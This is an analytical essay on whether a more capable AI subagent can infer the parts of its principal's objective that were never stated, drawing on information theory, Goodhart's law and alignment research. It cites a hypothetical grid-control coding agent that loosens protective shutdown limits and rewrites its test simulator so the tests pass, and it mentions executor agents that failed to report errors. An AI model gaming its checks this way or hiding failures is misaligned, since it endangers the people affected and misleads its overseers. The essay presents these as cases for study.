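# Can a more intelligent subagent recover an objective its principal never fully stated?

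## The question and the argument behind it

People delegate tasks to employees and contractors, and AI systems now delegate to other AI systems. The agent that delegates can rarely pass on everything it cares about, and researchers disagree on whether a sufficiently intelligent helper could work out the rest. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an agent that builds houses and sets up a subagent to build the stairs. A subagent that cares only about stairs may do things to the house that no house-builder would want, so it should care about stairs only in the context of a house. But if the agent gave it the whole goal of building a good house, the subagent would be a second house-builder, and the agent would have gained nothing by splitting up the task.

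They want a subgoal that "points back" to the main goal without containing it, and they leave open how to build one. They add that explicit delegation may turn out to be the easy case if one already knows how to delegate goals robustly, but whether anyone knows how to do that is the matter in dispute.

### The terms

The house-builder is the principal, the person or system that delegates a task and whose objective counts. The stair-builder is the delegate, the agent that receives the task, and is also a subagent because another agent created it. Suppose the house-builder wants stairs that people can climb with a child on one arm, that leave the front door free to open, and that leave enough money for the roof. These wishes are part of the full objective, which is everything about the outcome that matters to the principal, whether stated or not. The stated objective is the part that the principal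 passes on in words, code, a reward or a metric, which here might be "a staircase to the upper floor, as cheap as possible". A proxy is whatever the delegate optimises in place of the full objective. If the stair-builder only minimises cost, then cost is its proxy, and the cheapest staircase may well end half a metre from the front door, too close for the door to open fully.

The delegate can use other evidence and a prior as well as the stated objective. Its evidence is everything it can observe that bears on the full objective, including the instruction, the half-built house, the stairs the principal chose for earlier houses, and the answers to any questions. Its prior is what it considers likely about the full objective before it sees any evidence from this principal, for instance that people who order stairs also want to open their doors. The delegate and principal have a shared prior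 when the delegate's prior fits the principal well enough that the delegate's default guesses are mostly right.

The floor plan shows the front door, so a stair-builder who has the plan can work out that the stairs must clear it. That requirement is a discoverable gap, meaning that it was unstated but the delegate could infer it from available evidence. Suppose the house-builder also knows that the future owner's mother uses a walking frame, but no drawing, record or answer available to the stair-builder reflects this. Her needs are a missing gap. The stair-builder has no evidence about them and could meet them only by relying on a prior, such as a habit of building shallow steps in every house because somebody old will probably live there one day.

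### Delegation in present-day software

The staircase was a thought experiment in 2019, but this kind of delegation is now common in software. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for it, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the coding tools in which a main agent splits up a task and hands the pieces to subagents, each with a separate context window (the text that a model can see while it works). *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for computer-checked proofs in which an orchestrator dispatches subagents. A subagent cannot read the orchestrator's conversation and has only the instructions, notes and files that the orchestrator supplies.

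The second house-builder also appears in agent software, as an engineering fault. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, an account of their own company's coding agent, warn that an agent may hand its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, which does the same again, producing a long chain of agents and no work. Their software therefore requires a subagent that delegates further to state which part of the task it is handing off and which part it is keeping, and rejects the call if it keeps nothing. The rule limits how much work a delegate receives, but not how much it may know about the purpose of the work. This loosens the original dilemma somewhat, since a carpenter can know what a house is for without building one, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the longer brief.

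In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen when one agent briefs another. They gave four language models lists of factual questions, such as the release years of five books. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator had to pass each question to an executor running on the same model. Both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training cutoff. On later facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the orchestrated pair 66%. One orchestrator, looking up *The Calamity Club*, mistook the book for a film and told its executor to find the film. The executor was as intelligent as the orchestrator, but it never saw the user's list, which contained only books. The orchestrator added false information as well as omitting context, and Stojanovska and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to inefficient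 searches and to failures that executors did not report.

### A dispute from 2018

A compact version of the argument against the intelligent delegate appears in the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018; the first name is Demski's user name). This earlier version of their text, posted on the forum LessWrong, was where the stairs example first appeared. A commenter called nostalgebraist, who built machine-learning models at work, asked whether the worry covered every case in which a proxy differs from a goal, or only cases with intelligent subsystems. The commenter said that engineers handle the ordinary cases all the time. A model's loss function, the score that training drives down, may differ from the engineer's true goal, but the model controls only its output channel, and engineers can put safety limits on that channel from outside. One of nostalgebraist's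 own models only chose which items to show a user, and the commenter argued that not much could go wrong if a superhuman intelligence replaced it but had the same output channel.

David Manheim, who works on how metrics fail, replied that the discussion had assumed the principal cannot pass the full objective to the subsystem. He concluded that the difficulty "isn't going to depend on whether the subsystem is really smart or really dumb". He wrote that the problem is fundamental if nobody can tell the subsystem enough to solve the task.

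The two were partly addressing different questions. Limits on an output channel bound the damage that a delegate can do, and they work best where the principal wants little from it. Manheim's point concerns whether the delegate can do the job at all. A stair-builder that may only submit drawings will not wreck a house, but it may still draw the stairs across the front door every time. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same thread that an agent could pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies, much as he writes a post without making every sentence as concise as possible. That also limits harm, but a delegate needs to know what people normally do in order to use "normal" strategies, and the subgoal does not contain that information.

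Manheim's reply also has a weakness, in its use of the word "tell". The delegate might have other ways to learn what the principal cannot tell it, and Manheim's comment does not consider any of them.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Both commenters had in mind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the full objective once an agent optimises it hard. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated a version of it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants.

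- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in the proxy, so that a basketball team picked by height alone plays worse than its heights would suggest.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leads into conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the proxy and the goal going together, as when cheap stairs are usually sensible stairs and the cheapest possible stairs are a ladder.
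- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks or bypasses its link with the goal, as with carrying an umbrella around to make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy, as in the (perhaps legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes this classification, objecting that the adversarial class is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional one does not feel like what the original law was about. But the regressional variant is the only one with a known remedy, the Bayes estimate, which lowers a high score by the amount probably due to luck. Manheim conceded this to nostalgebraist, "but only once the goal is well-defined". A delegate that lacks part of the goal cannot make the correction properly because it does not know how the proxy relates to the goal. For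 the other variants, Manheim wrote, there are only mitigations with drawbacks.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The stated objective leaves out something that matters to the principal.
2. Capability processes information about what the principal wants and does not create it.
3. No other evidence fills the gap unless principal and delegate already share assumptions about what that evidence means.
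4. A delegate that optimises what remains fails the principal.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, a delegate without the right assumptions cannot recover the full objective, however intelligent it is, and premise 4 is why this matters.

The claim that something always stays unstated has the widest support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw it from law and economics. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people routinely cannot write one. People cannot foresee every state, or describe or verify some of those they do foresee, and drafting costs money. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. *Societal Alignment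 Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, and Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call misspecification inevitable. "Routinely" seems safer than "always", because for some narrow tasks a principal can state everything that matters, or nearly everything.

Premise 2 is nearly a truism once we specify what the delegate can observe, and most of the disagreement over it is about what "capability" means.

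The argument depends most on premise 3, which concerns shared assumptions. A delegate that watches the principal choose cheap pine for a staircase learns little until it assumes something about the reason, which might be thrift, taste or a mistake. A normative assumption is an assumption about what someone wants, or how rationally they pursue it, that observation alone cannot establish. The reply to the argument is that delegates do need such assumptions, but that language, context and common human concepts supply them, and do so better as models improve. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield already suggest something similar. They say that contracts between people work despite their gaps because culture and law provide implied terms, and they propose research on AI that can read in those terms as people do. The reply is consistent with premise 3, which allows for an exception with the word "unless".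 The two sides disagree about how often that exception applies, and whether it applies more often as models grow.

In premise 4, "fails" can mean that the principal gets less than was possible or that the principal ends up worse off than before. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a toy case in which value is the sum of happiness and beauty, resources are limited, and an optimiser pursues happiness alone. It ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the optimiser starts with 3 units of each, and rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 units of each. Both results are below the best achievable total of about 6.6, but only the first leaves the principal worse off than before. Maier and colleagues consider that outcome a plausible default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, though the theorems behind their view cover only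 particular families of probability distributions.

### What "more capable" and "recover" can mean

"More capable" can mean that a delegate draws better inferences from the evidence it already has. It can also mean that the delegate is better at gathering evidence. When working on a house plan, for example, it might ask the right question, visit the site or look up the principal's earlier houses. Or it can mean that the delegate starts with wider background knowledge, such as how people use stairs and doors.

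Manheim's "smart or dumb" is most convincing for inference from fixed evidence, but even there it needs a qualification, since a sharper stair-builder notices the door on the plan that a duller one overlooks. Better inference closes discoverable gaps, but for missing ones it can only make the best of the delegate's prior. Better evidence-gathering can make a missing gap discoverable. For example, a stair-builder that thinks of phoning the future owner, and has permission to, may learn about the walking frame. Background knowledge adds no evidence about this principal, but it can improve the prior enough to make the default guess right, at least for a client who resembles other clients. A newer language model usually improves on an older one in all of these respects at once, so the fact that it fills more gaps does not show which capability is responsible.

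"Recover" is just as imprecise. A delegate might identify the full objective by picking the right one out of the candidates, act on it, or merely notice that the stated part is incomplete, and it can do any of these without the others. An objective is identifiable when the available evidence, with stated assumptions, narrows the candidates to one or to a set of equivalent ones. A carpenter who builds by local custom may produce exactly the right stairs without being able to list what the client cares about. A delegate may also understand the objective without acting on it. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to get a subsystem to do a task and not just convince the wider system that it is doing it. A delegate that aims only to convince may still understand the objective.

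Noticing that something is missing demands the least of a subagent. A stair-builder can see that nobody has mentioned who will live in the house and stop to ask, without having any idea of the answer. If an executor were sent to find a film called *The Calamity Club* and found only a novel, it would have reason to send the question back, even without having seen the user's list.

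## Why intelligence cannot create missing information

Manheim's remark about smart and dumb subsystems has an exact counterpart in information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The theory starts with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, an answer of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy of an unknown quantity is the average surprise over all the values it might take. Ten tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of ten bits, while a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has only about 0.29 bits per toss because the result is easier to predict.

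Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much can be learned about X from Y. It is the entropy of X minus the average entropy of X that remains after observing Y, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

Now suppose that someone computes Z from Y and has no other access to X. By the data-processing inequality, Z cannot reveal more about X than Y does, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). In *Lecture 4*, part of a university course on information theory, Xie summarizes this as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof calculates the information Y and Z jointly give about X in two ways. The first starts with I(X; Y) and adds nothing for Z, because Z was computed from Y alone. The second starts with I(X; Z) and adds whatever more Y reveals, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

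For a delegate, X is the full objective, Y is the evidence, and Z is whatever the delegate concludes or builds. Premise 2 is this inequality applied to delegation.

### Ten preferences, four of them stated

Suppose a client has ten yes/no preferences about a staircase, such as whether it should have carpet, a second handrail or closed risers, and tells the stair-builder four of them. Six bits are missing, so 64 objectives fit what she said. If the six unstated preferences are independent of one another and of the four, and each is as likely to be yes as no, then all 64 objectives are equally likely. However well a delegate reasons, it will get all six right at most 1 time in 64, and on average it will guess three of them correctly.

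Fano's inequality, which Xie also proves, generalizes this limit. The chance of error is at least (missing bits − 1) / log₂(number of candidates), which here is (6 − 1)/6, or 83%. The actual chance of error is 63/64, or 98%, so the bound is loose here, but it holds for any method of guessing.

This limit depends on the preferences being independent. If two of the unstated preferences always followed from the four she stated, a competent delegate would work them out, only four bits would be missing, and the limit would rise to 1 in 16.

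A shared prior changes the numbers much more. Suppose the delegate has a default guess for each unstated preference, and each guess is 95% likely to be right. The missing information falls from six bits to about 1.7, and a delegate that builds the default staircase gets every preference right 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). The client can say less because the delegate already knows what clients tend to want. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) includes "the savings possible due to the statistical structure of the original message" among its subjects.

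About 3% of these clients will depart from the default on two or more of the six. For a client who departs on exactly two, the delegate gets both wrong while believing it has a 74% chance of having got all six right. That figure is correct for clients in general, so a more intelligent delegate would find no mistake in the reasoning. The prior even makes this client harder to serve, because the delegate gives her actual combination a probability of about 0.2%. That is almost nine bits of surprise, compared with six for a delegate with no defaults.

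### What computation can add

Machine-learning practice seems to contradict the data processing inequality. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games using only the rules and games against itself. By Shannon's measure, it learned almost nothing, and they think that description is plainly wrong. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* similarly observes that practitioners routinely process images and signals before classifying them, even though this cannot help an ideal classifier.

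Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain information about the enemy's plans, but nobody can use that information before decrypting the messages. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to the family of models an observer can run, and under that definition computation does create usable information.

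Two properties of this measure of usable information are relevant to delegates. Expanding an observer's family of models never increases the uncertainty left after it sees the evidence, and an observer that can run every possible model arrives at Shannon's figure. But if the evidence is independent of the unknown, the usable information is zero for every observer, however powerful.

Greater capability can improve a delegate's accuracy only up to the limit set by its evidence and prior. If the client has left her other six preferences in a notebook on the site, written in an old shorthand, a delegate that can read the shorthand gets all six right every time, while a weaker one that cannot gets them right 1 time in 64. If there is no notebook, both get them right 1 time in 64. AlphaZero had the information it needed, as in the notebook case, because the rules of a game determine which moves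 win, whereas what the client said about carpet does not determine how she feels about handrails.

### How long would the message have to be?

The client could close the six-bit gap by stating just six more preferences. Premise 1 causes serious trouble only if the part that matters is too large to state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that it often is.

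In their model a designer has a true reward function R, which gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. An outcome is everything that follows from the agent's conduct. For a coding agent it might be the entire future record of prompts, data and test logs. The designer cannot hand over R, and sends a message M from which the agent constructs a proxy reward function P. The message might be code, a written constitution, or thousands of human choices between pairs of answers. Since P depends on R only through M, the three form a chain:

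R → M → P

A message M of k bits has an entropy of at most k bits, so the proxy P can share at most k bits of information with it. By the data-processing inequality, P cannot contain more information about R than about M. Therefore k ≥ I(R; P), meaning the message must be at least as long as the information about R that ends up in the proxy. If the designer can vary the message's length to suit R, the average can be slightly shorter, but for 1,000 bits of information it is still at least about 989 bits.

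The agent then learns its environment perfectly and chooses the policy (its complete plan of action) with the highest expected score under P. In this model, capability means knowing how to bring about outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about R or the environment. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The "primordial value" is what the designer gets when a fully capable agent maximises the best reward function that contains no information about R. They expect this to be close to zero, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world into something of no use to anyone. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which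 lies somewhere between the primordial value plus half a standard deviation and the contemporary value.

That definition depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At the top of the range, an agent is catastrophic if it does slightly worse than an untrained network would, while at the bottom it has to destroy nearly everything of value. Their example is a disaster on any reading of the definition. A coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. It loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would probably do less harm, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

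The main theorem has three conditions. The agent's expected true reward reaches the safety threshold. The results that an agent can bring about in the environment are independent of R. And the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from a single distribution. Under these conditions,

I(R; P) ≥ (1/a) × D(s ‖ u)

Here s is the safety threshold and u is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability u. D grows as u approaches zero. Attainability, a, is the chance that a fully capable agent aiming at a particular outcome can produce it, averaged over the possible environments. The formula uses the value of a for the most attainable outcome.

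If a is one in a million, the simplest version of the proof amounts to sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which the environment will allow. Because the designer does not know which one, a reliably safe proxy must work for most of them, meaning that the outcome it scores highest within each of those groups must be safe. Rewards are independent, so information about one group does not help with another, and the bits needed add up across the million groups. This is where the factor 1/a comes from. Marklund and colleagues describe the result as a contingency plan.

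With illustrative values of s = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, so an attainability of one in a million requires 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts one human comparison between two answers at one or two bits, so the designer would need to collect at least one to two million comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible.

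Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for the coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the contingency plan lists millions or billions of outcomes. But D grows with the number of bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not with the number needed to write one out in full. Terabytes would be right only if safe outcomes were an unimaginably small share of the total. They may be that rare if the total includes every possible stream of log data, since most such streams are noise. However, Marklund and colleagues offer the figure as an illustration and do not derive it.

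### What the theorem assumes

The least realistic condition is that rewards are independent. A client who likes steps 17 centimetres high will not hate them at 17.1, a problem Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second theorem in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula is the same, except that a now refers to reaching a cell rather than a single outcome. They argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps if similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments. It helps enormously if those environments differ. For example, if a cell holds a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a capable agent can reach the cell about 63% of the time, and the multiplier drops from a million to less than two.

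Attainable results probably also depend on what people want, because people have built much of the world to suit themselves. For instance, standard timber sizes and building codes make a comfortable staircase easier to build than a painful one.

Another objection is that an intelligent delegate would treat the proxy as evidence and maximise its best estimate of the true reward, rather than maximise the proxy literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed roughly this. The agent infers the true reward from the proxy and the setting the designer had in mind when writing it, then plans cautiously. Marklund and colleagues address part of this objection in an appendix. If the agent replaces the proxy P with the expected value of the true reward R given P, the true result is never worse, but the same bound still applies. An agent with too few bits of information about R falls below the threshold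 even when it makes the best statistical use of the proxy.

However, this estimate uses only the proxy. The agent knows its environment perfectly, but the model does not let it use that knowledge to revise its view of R. An agent that maximised the expected true reward given both the proxy *and* the environment could always fall back on the best uninformed policy. On average it would then do at least as well as the contemporary value, so by definition there would be no catastrophe. This requires the agent to have a correct prior about how environments and preferences are related. It would have no reason to fall back on any policy unless it started with something like the belief that ordinary conduct usually leaves people no worse off, which is close to what Shah meant by "normal" strategies.

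The theorem also covers only objectives that score outcomes. Marklund and colleagues exclude objectives that score the actions themselves, such as those used to train a model to imitate people. They say that a system with frozen parameters does not explicitly maximise an outcome-based objective once it is in use, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it did. Their results cover the objectives that developers now produce, but it is less clear whether they apply to the delegates in use today.

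### Is human text part of the message?

Marklund and colleagues include in the message M everything through which the proxy P depends on the designer's preferences R. When developers fit a reward model to human choices, they usually start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. What people write reflects what they want, and the designer presumably wants many of the same things. The text therefore gives information about R, so M must include it for the chain from R through M to P to hold.

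A message must be at least as long as the information it carries. A message that includes a terabyte of text easily meets that lower bound, but this does not prove much, because a long message can carry very little information, and most of that text has nothing to do with one client's staircase.

The other way to count the information is to move the text into the prior and count only what this designer adds. The message is short again, but rewards no longer look like independent random draws, and the best "uninformed" reward function is now the best guess from everything that people have written. Its primordial value, u, might be well above zero. As u rises, D shrinks, and once u reaches the safety threshold, the theorem gives no bound. In the staircase example, the corresponding "uninformed" objective is the list of defaults, which is wholly right for 74% of clients before anyone has sent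 a message.

An analysis can count the text as part of the message or as part of the delegate's prior. If it leaves the text out of the message and also assumes a nearly empty prior, it does not describe a delegate built on a language model, which has the text in one or the other. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about delegates *without* a shared prior, and it supports premises 1 and 2 for them. Whether text supplies the right defaults is a separate problem, and text does not help a client who departs from those defaults.

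### Why less capability can be better

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and moves towards those that the proxy scores highly, but is penalised for moving far. However few bits the proxy carries, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The result requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. A slight move towards high scores favours good policies more often than bad ones, whereas an agent that fully maximises the score mostly selects for noise.

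Developers already do something similar when they hold a model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. But the theorem guarantees only some improvement, possibly tiny, and only for a suitable proxy. Marklund and colleagues promise more than the theorem does when they write that limiting capability by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes".

Capability is harmful here but was at worst useless in the staircase example because the two agents use it differently. The stair-builder used its intelligence to work out what the client wanted, and the worst that could happen was that it ran out of evidence. The agent in the theorem uses all of its intelligence to achieve a goal that it never revises. A real delegate does some of both, so making it more capable could help or hurt, depending on which task it uses the extra capability for.

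### A delegate that goes looking

The argument so far assumes the evidence is fixed, but a capable delegate can ask the client about the other six preferences. Six honest answers would raise its chance of getting them all right from 1 in 64 to certainty. Marklund and colleagues' agent receives its objective once, before it learns about the environment. They expect it to do better if it can get feedback as it acts, ask the designer questions, or learn from the environment what the designer wants, but they leave the conditions for this to future work.

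The objection does not affect premise 2, because an answer is new evidence and the inequality still applies to the larger body of evidence. It does weaken premise 3, because other evidence may fill the gap. Only the final clause of premise 3, about shared assumptions, still holds, though interpreting a plain yes or no requires weaker assumptions than inferring wishes from behavior.

Researchers have studied such delegates in models called assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a version in which a human and an assistant act together for a shared reward that depends on hidden parameters, and the assistant does best by learning about them as it works. The game draws these parameters from a distribution fixed in advance, so it includes a prior from the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the game to many rounds and lets the human's preferences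 change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed beforehand. If preferences can change in response to play, there are fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn. A delegate can also look for informative situations, as in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), where the agent proposes new environments to the designer, choosing those it expects to provide the most mutual information about the true reward.

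Questions take time and patience, so a delegate has to decide whether one is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the expected reward of acting after an answer, minus a penalty for asking, with that of acting at once. The ten preferences show how this comparison can go wrong. Suppose that only a wholly correct staircase has any value and that each question subtracts 5% of that value. Without a shared prior, one question raises the chance of success from 1 in 64 to 1 in 32, a gain of less than two percentage points, so a delegate that looks only one question ahead never asks. Yet asking all six questions would subtract 30% and raise the chance of success from under 2% to 100%. One-step calculations like this are common because longer ones take a lot of computation.

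When each default is right 95% of the time, asking the same six questions takes away 30% and adds only 26 points, so the delegate does better on average by not asking. But not asking gives a worse result to a client who departs from the default on two items. A good prior makes questions look less worthwhile for every client, including those who most need to be asked.

A delegate must also notice that there is something to ask about. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) treats this as the step before any search for evidence, and grants that no available evidence can close some gaps. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with parts of the instructions removed or made vague. When the goal was unclear, the agents' completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, in part because some of them stopped to ask. When a constraint was missing, they completed slightly more tasks than with full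 instructions, but every completed run failed the constraint checks. This weakens the objection, because a missing constraint does not interrupt the work as a missing goal does, and the requirements that principals forget to mention are often constraints, such as that the front door must still open.

Training can make an agent better at asking for missing information. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions in one test set, and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. Some gaps are discoverable, meaning the agent can fill them without asking the principal. *LHAW* (2026), another set of underspecified tasks, classes a gap as benign if the agent can fill it by exploring, for example by listing the contents of a folder.

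The last limit comes from the principal. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human feedback as two steps, in which a person's values shape an internal judgement and that judgement shapes what the person says. Each step can lose information, and Fano's inequality then gives a minimum level of error. If 64 objectives are equally likely and the person can convey only two bits about the right one, a delegate scored simply as right or wrong will be wrong at least half the time. More labels of the same kind do not lower that minimum. Better questions might, if the person has more to convey, so Cao recommends deciding carefully where to use people's limited capacity to judge. But some of the information can be lost before anyone asks a question. A client who has only ever lived in a bungalow may not know whether she minds open risers, but she will probably give an answer anyway if the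 stair-builder asks.

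## What watching the principal can and cannot reveal

A client who has built ten houses has made thousands of decisions about stairs without explaining any of them. Short of asking her, a delegate has no richer evidence of what she wants than these decisions. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer what someone wants from such decisions. They start from a policy and look for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high score.

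An algorithm can infer what people want from what they do only if it has a model of how their goals lead to their actions. The earliest algorithms modeled people as acting optimally. Most later ones model them as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they value more but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake.

Suppose the client has not fitted a handrail in any of her ten houses. If she mildly wanted rails and chose them 60% of the time, the chance of her leaving them out of all ten would be about 0.01%. If she mildly disliked them and chose them 40% of the time, it would be about 0.6%. Her record therefore favours dislike by 58 to 1, and after twenty houses without rails the ratio would be more than 3,000 to 1. But she may want rails and forget to order them every time. Noisy rationality assumes that slips are random, so it doesn't account for her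 repeating the same one in every house. If she is forgetting, the delegate becomes more confident in the wrong answer the longer it watches her.

### One habit, six explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a delegate can learn without assuming how rational the person is. They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward into her policy, π = p(R). The planner contains all her skill, biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness.

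The setup puts the delegate in an unrealistically strong position. The delegate knows the environment and the principal's entire policy π, so it can already predict what she would do in any situation and would learn nothing from watching her longer. Its only remaining task is to split π into p and R.

There is no unique way to split the principal's policy π into a reward function and a planner that maps rewards to behaviour. Any reward function, paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π, reproduces her behaviour exactly. Similarly, knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 tells you almost nothing about the first, because the second can be chosen to fit.

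The missing handrails have at least these explanations:

| What she wants | How she plans | What a helpful stair-builder would do |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs without a rail | Competently | Leave the rail out |
| Stairs with a rail | She forgets to order it | Fit a rail |
| Nobody to fall | She wrongly thinks rails are useless | Fit a rail |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the most rewarding action at each moment | Leave the rail out |
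| The opposite of everything she does | She takes the least rewarding action at each moment | Fit a rail and reverse her other habits |
| Nothing | She follows her habits whatever the reward | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three rows degenerate pairs. In the fourth row, the reward function gives 1 point for whatever action her policy takes and 0 for any other, so a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, reproduces the policy. The fifth row reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner, which leaves the policy unchanged. In the sixth row, the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner alone determines the policy.

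The delegate in this model already knows what the client does when reminded about the rail, but that does not show whether she had forgotten it or dislikes rails. If she fits one after a reminder, the reminder may have brought back a wish that had slipped her mind, or it may have pressured her into accepting a rail she dislikes. In everyday life, most people would conclude that she had forgotten. That inference assumes that people act more in line with their wishes when reminded. The assumption is sensible but normative, and no further observation of her behaviour can establish it.

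### How badly could the delegate do?

A delegate's regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have obtained under the true reward function and the reward the delegate's policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the delegate follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half the greatest possible regret.

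To see why, suppose the right decision about the rail is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so that the reward function for a client who wants a rail is the exact negative of the one for a client who does not. If the stair-builder fits a rail, its regret is 0 when the client wants one and 2 when she does not. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

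This bound covers every possible reward function, including that of a client who wants the opposite of everything she does. A stair-builder with a decent prior would do much better with most clients. The theorem shows only that the builder cannot get this improvement from the client's behaviour alone.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Its most general formal version measures an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this measure gives no reason to reject the hypothesis that the client wants the opposite of everything she does.

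If a planner and reward fit her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces her policy. That step takes one short instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can build each of the three degenerate pairs from it in a few lines, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so even if the delegate found the true pair, it would find another of about the same length in which she wants the opposite.

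The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but have no proof. Their main reason is that a sensible pair contains information about mistakes. One could use it to calculate how far a person falls short of her own interests in every situation, whereas for the degenerate pairs the answer is a trivial constant. A sensible pair would have to get the details of real mistakes right, and those are complicated. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

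They also argue that the policy does not determine what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

The conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. A pair can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the client's behaviour represents what she wants and then the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. The degenerate pairs would have to contain that program plus a few extra lines, so a search in order of length would reach the sensible pair first.

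Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. This would effectively rule out the degenerate pairs if the sensible pair were the shortest. But if the sensible pair needed even a hundred extra bits to describe her mistakes, it would have practically no chance. Nobody knows how to measure which pair is shorter for a person.

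Another objection is that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people would accept. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty initial state followed by a law that everything happens exactly as it did.

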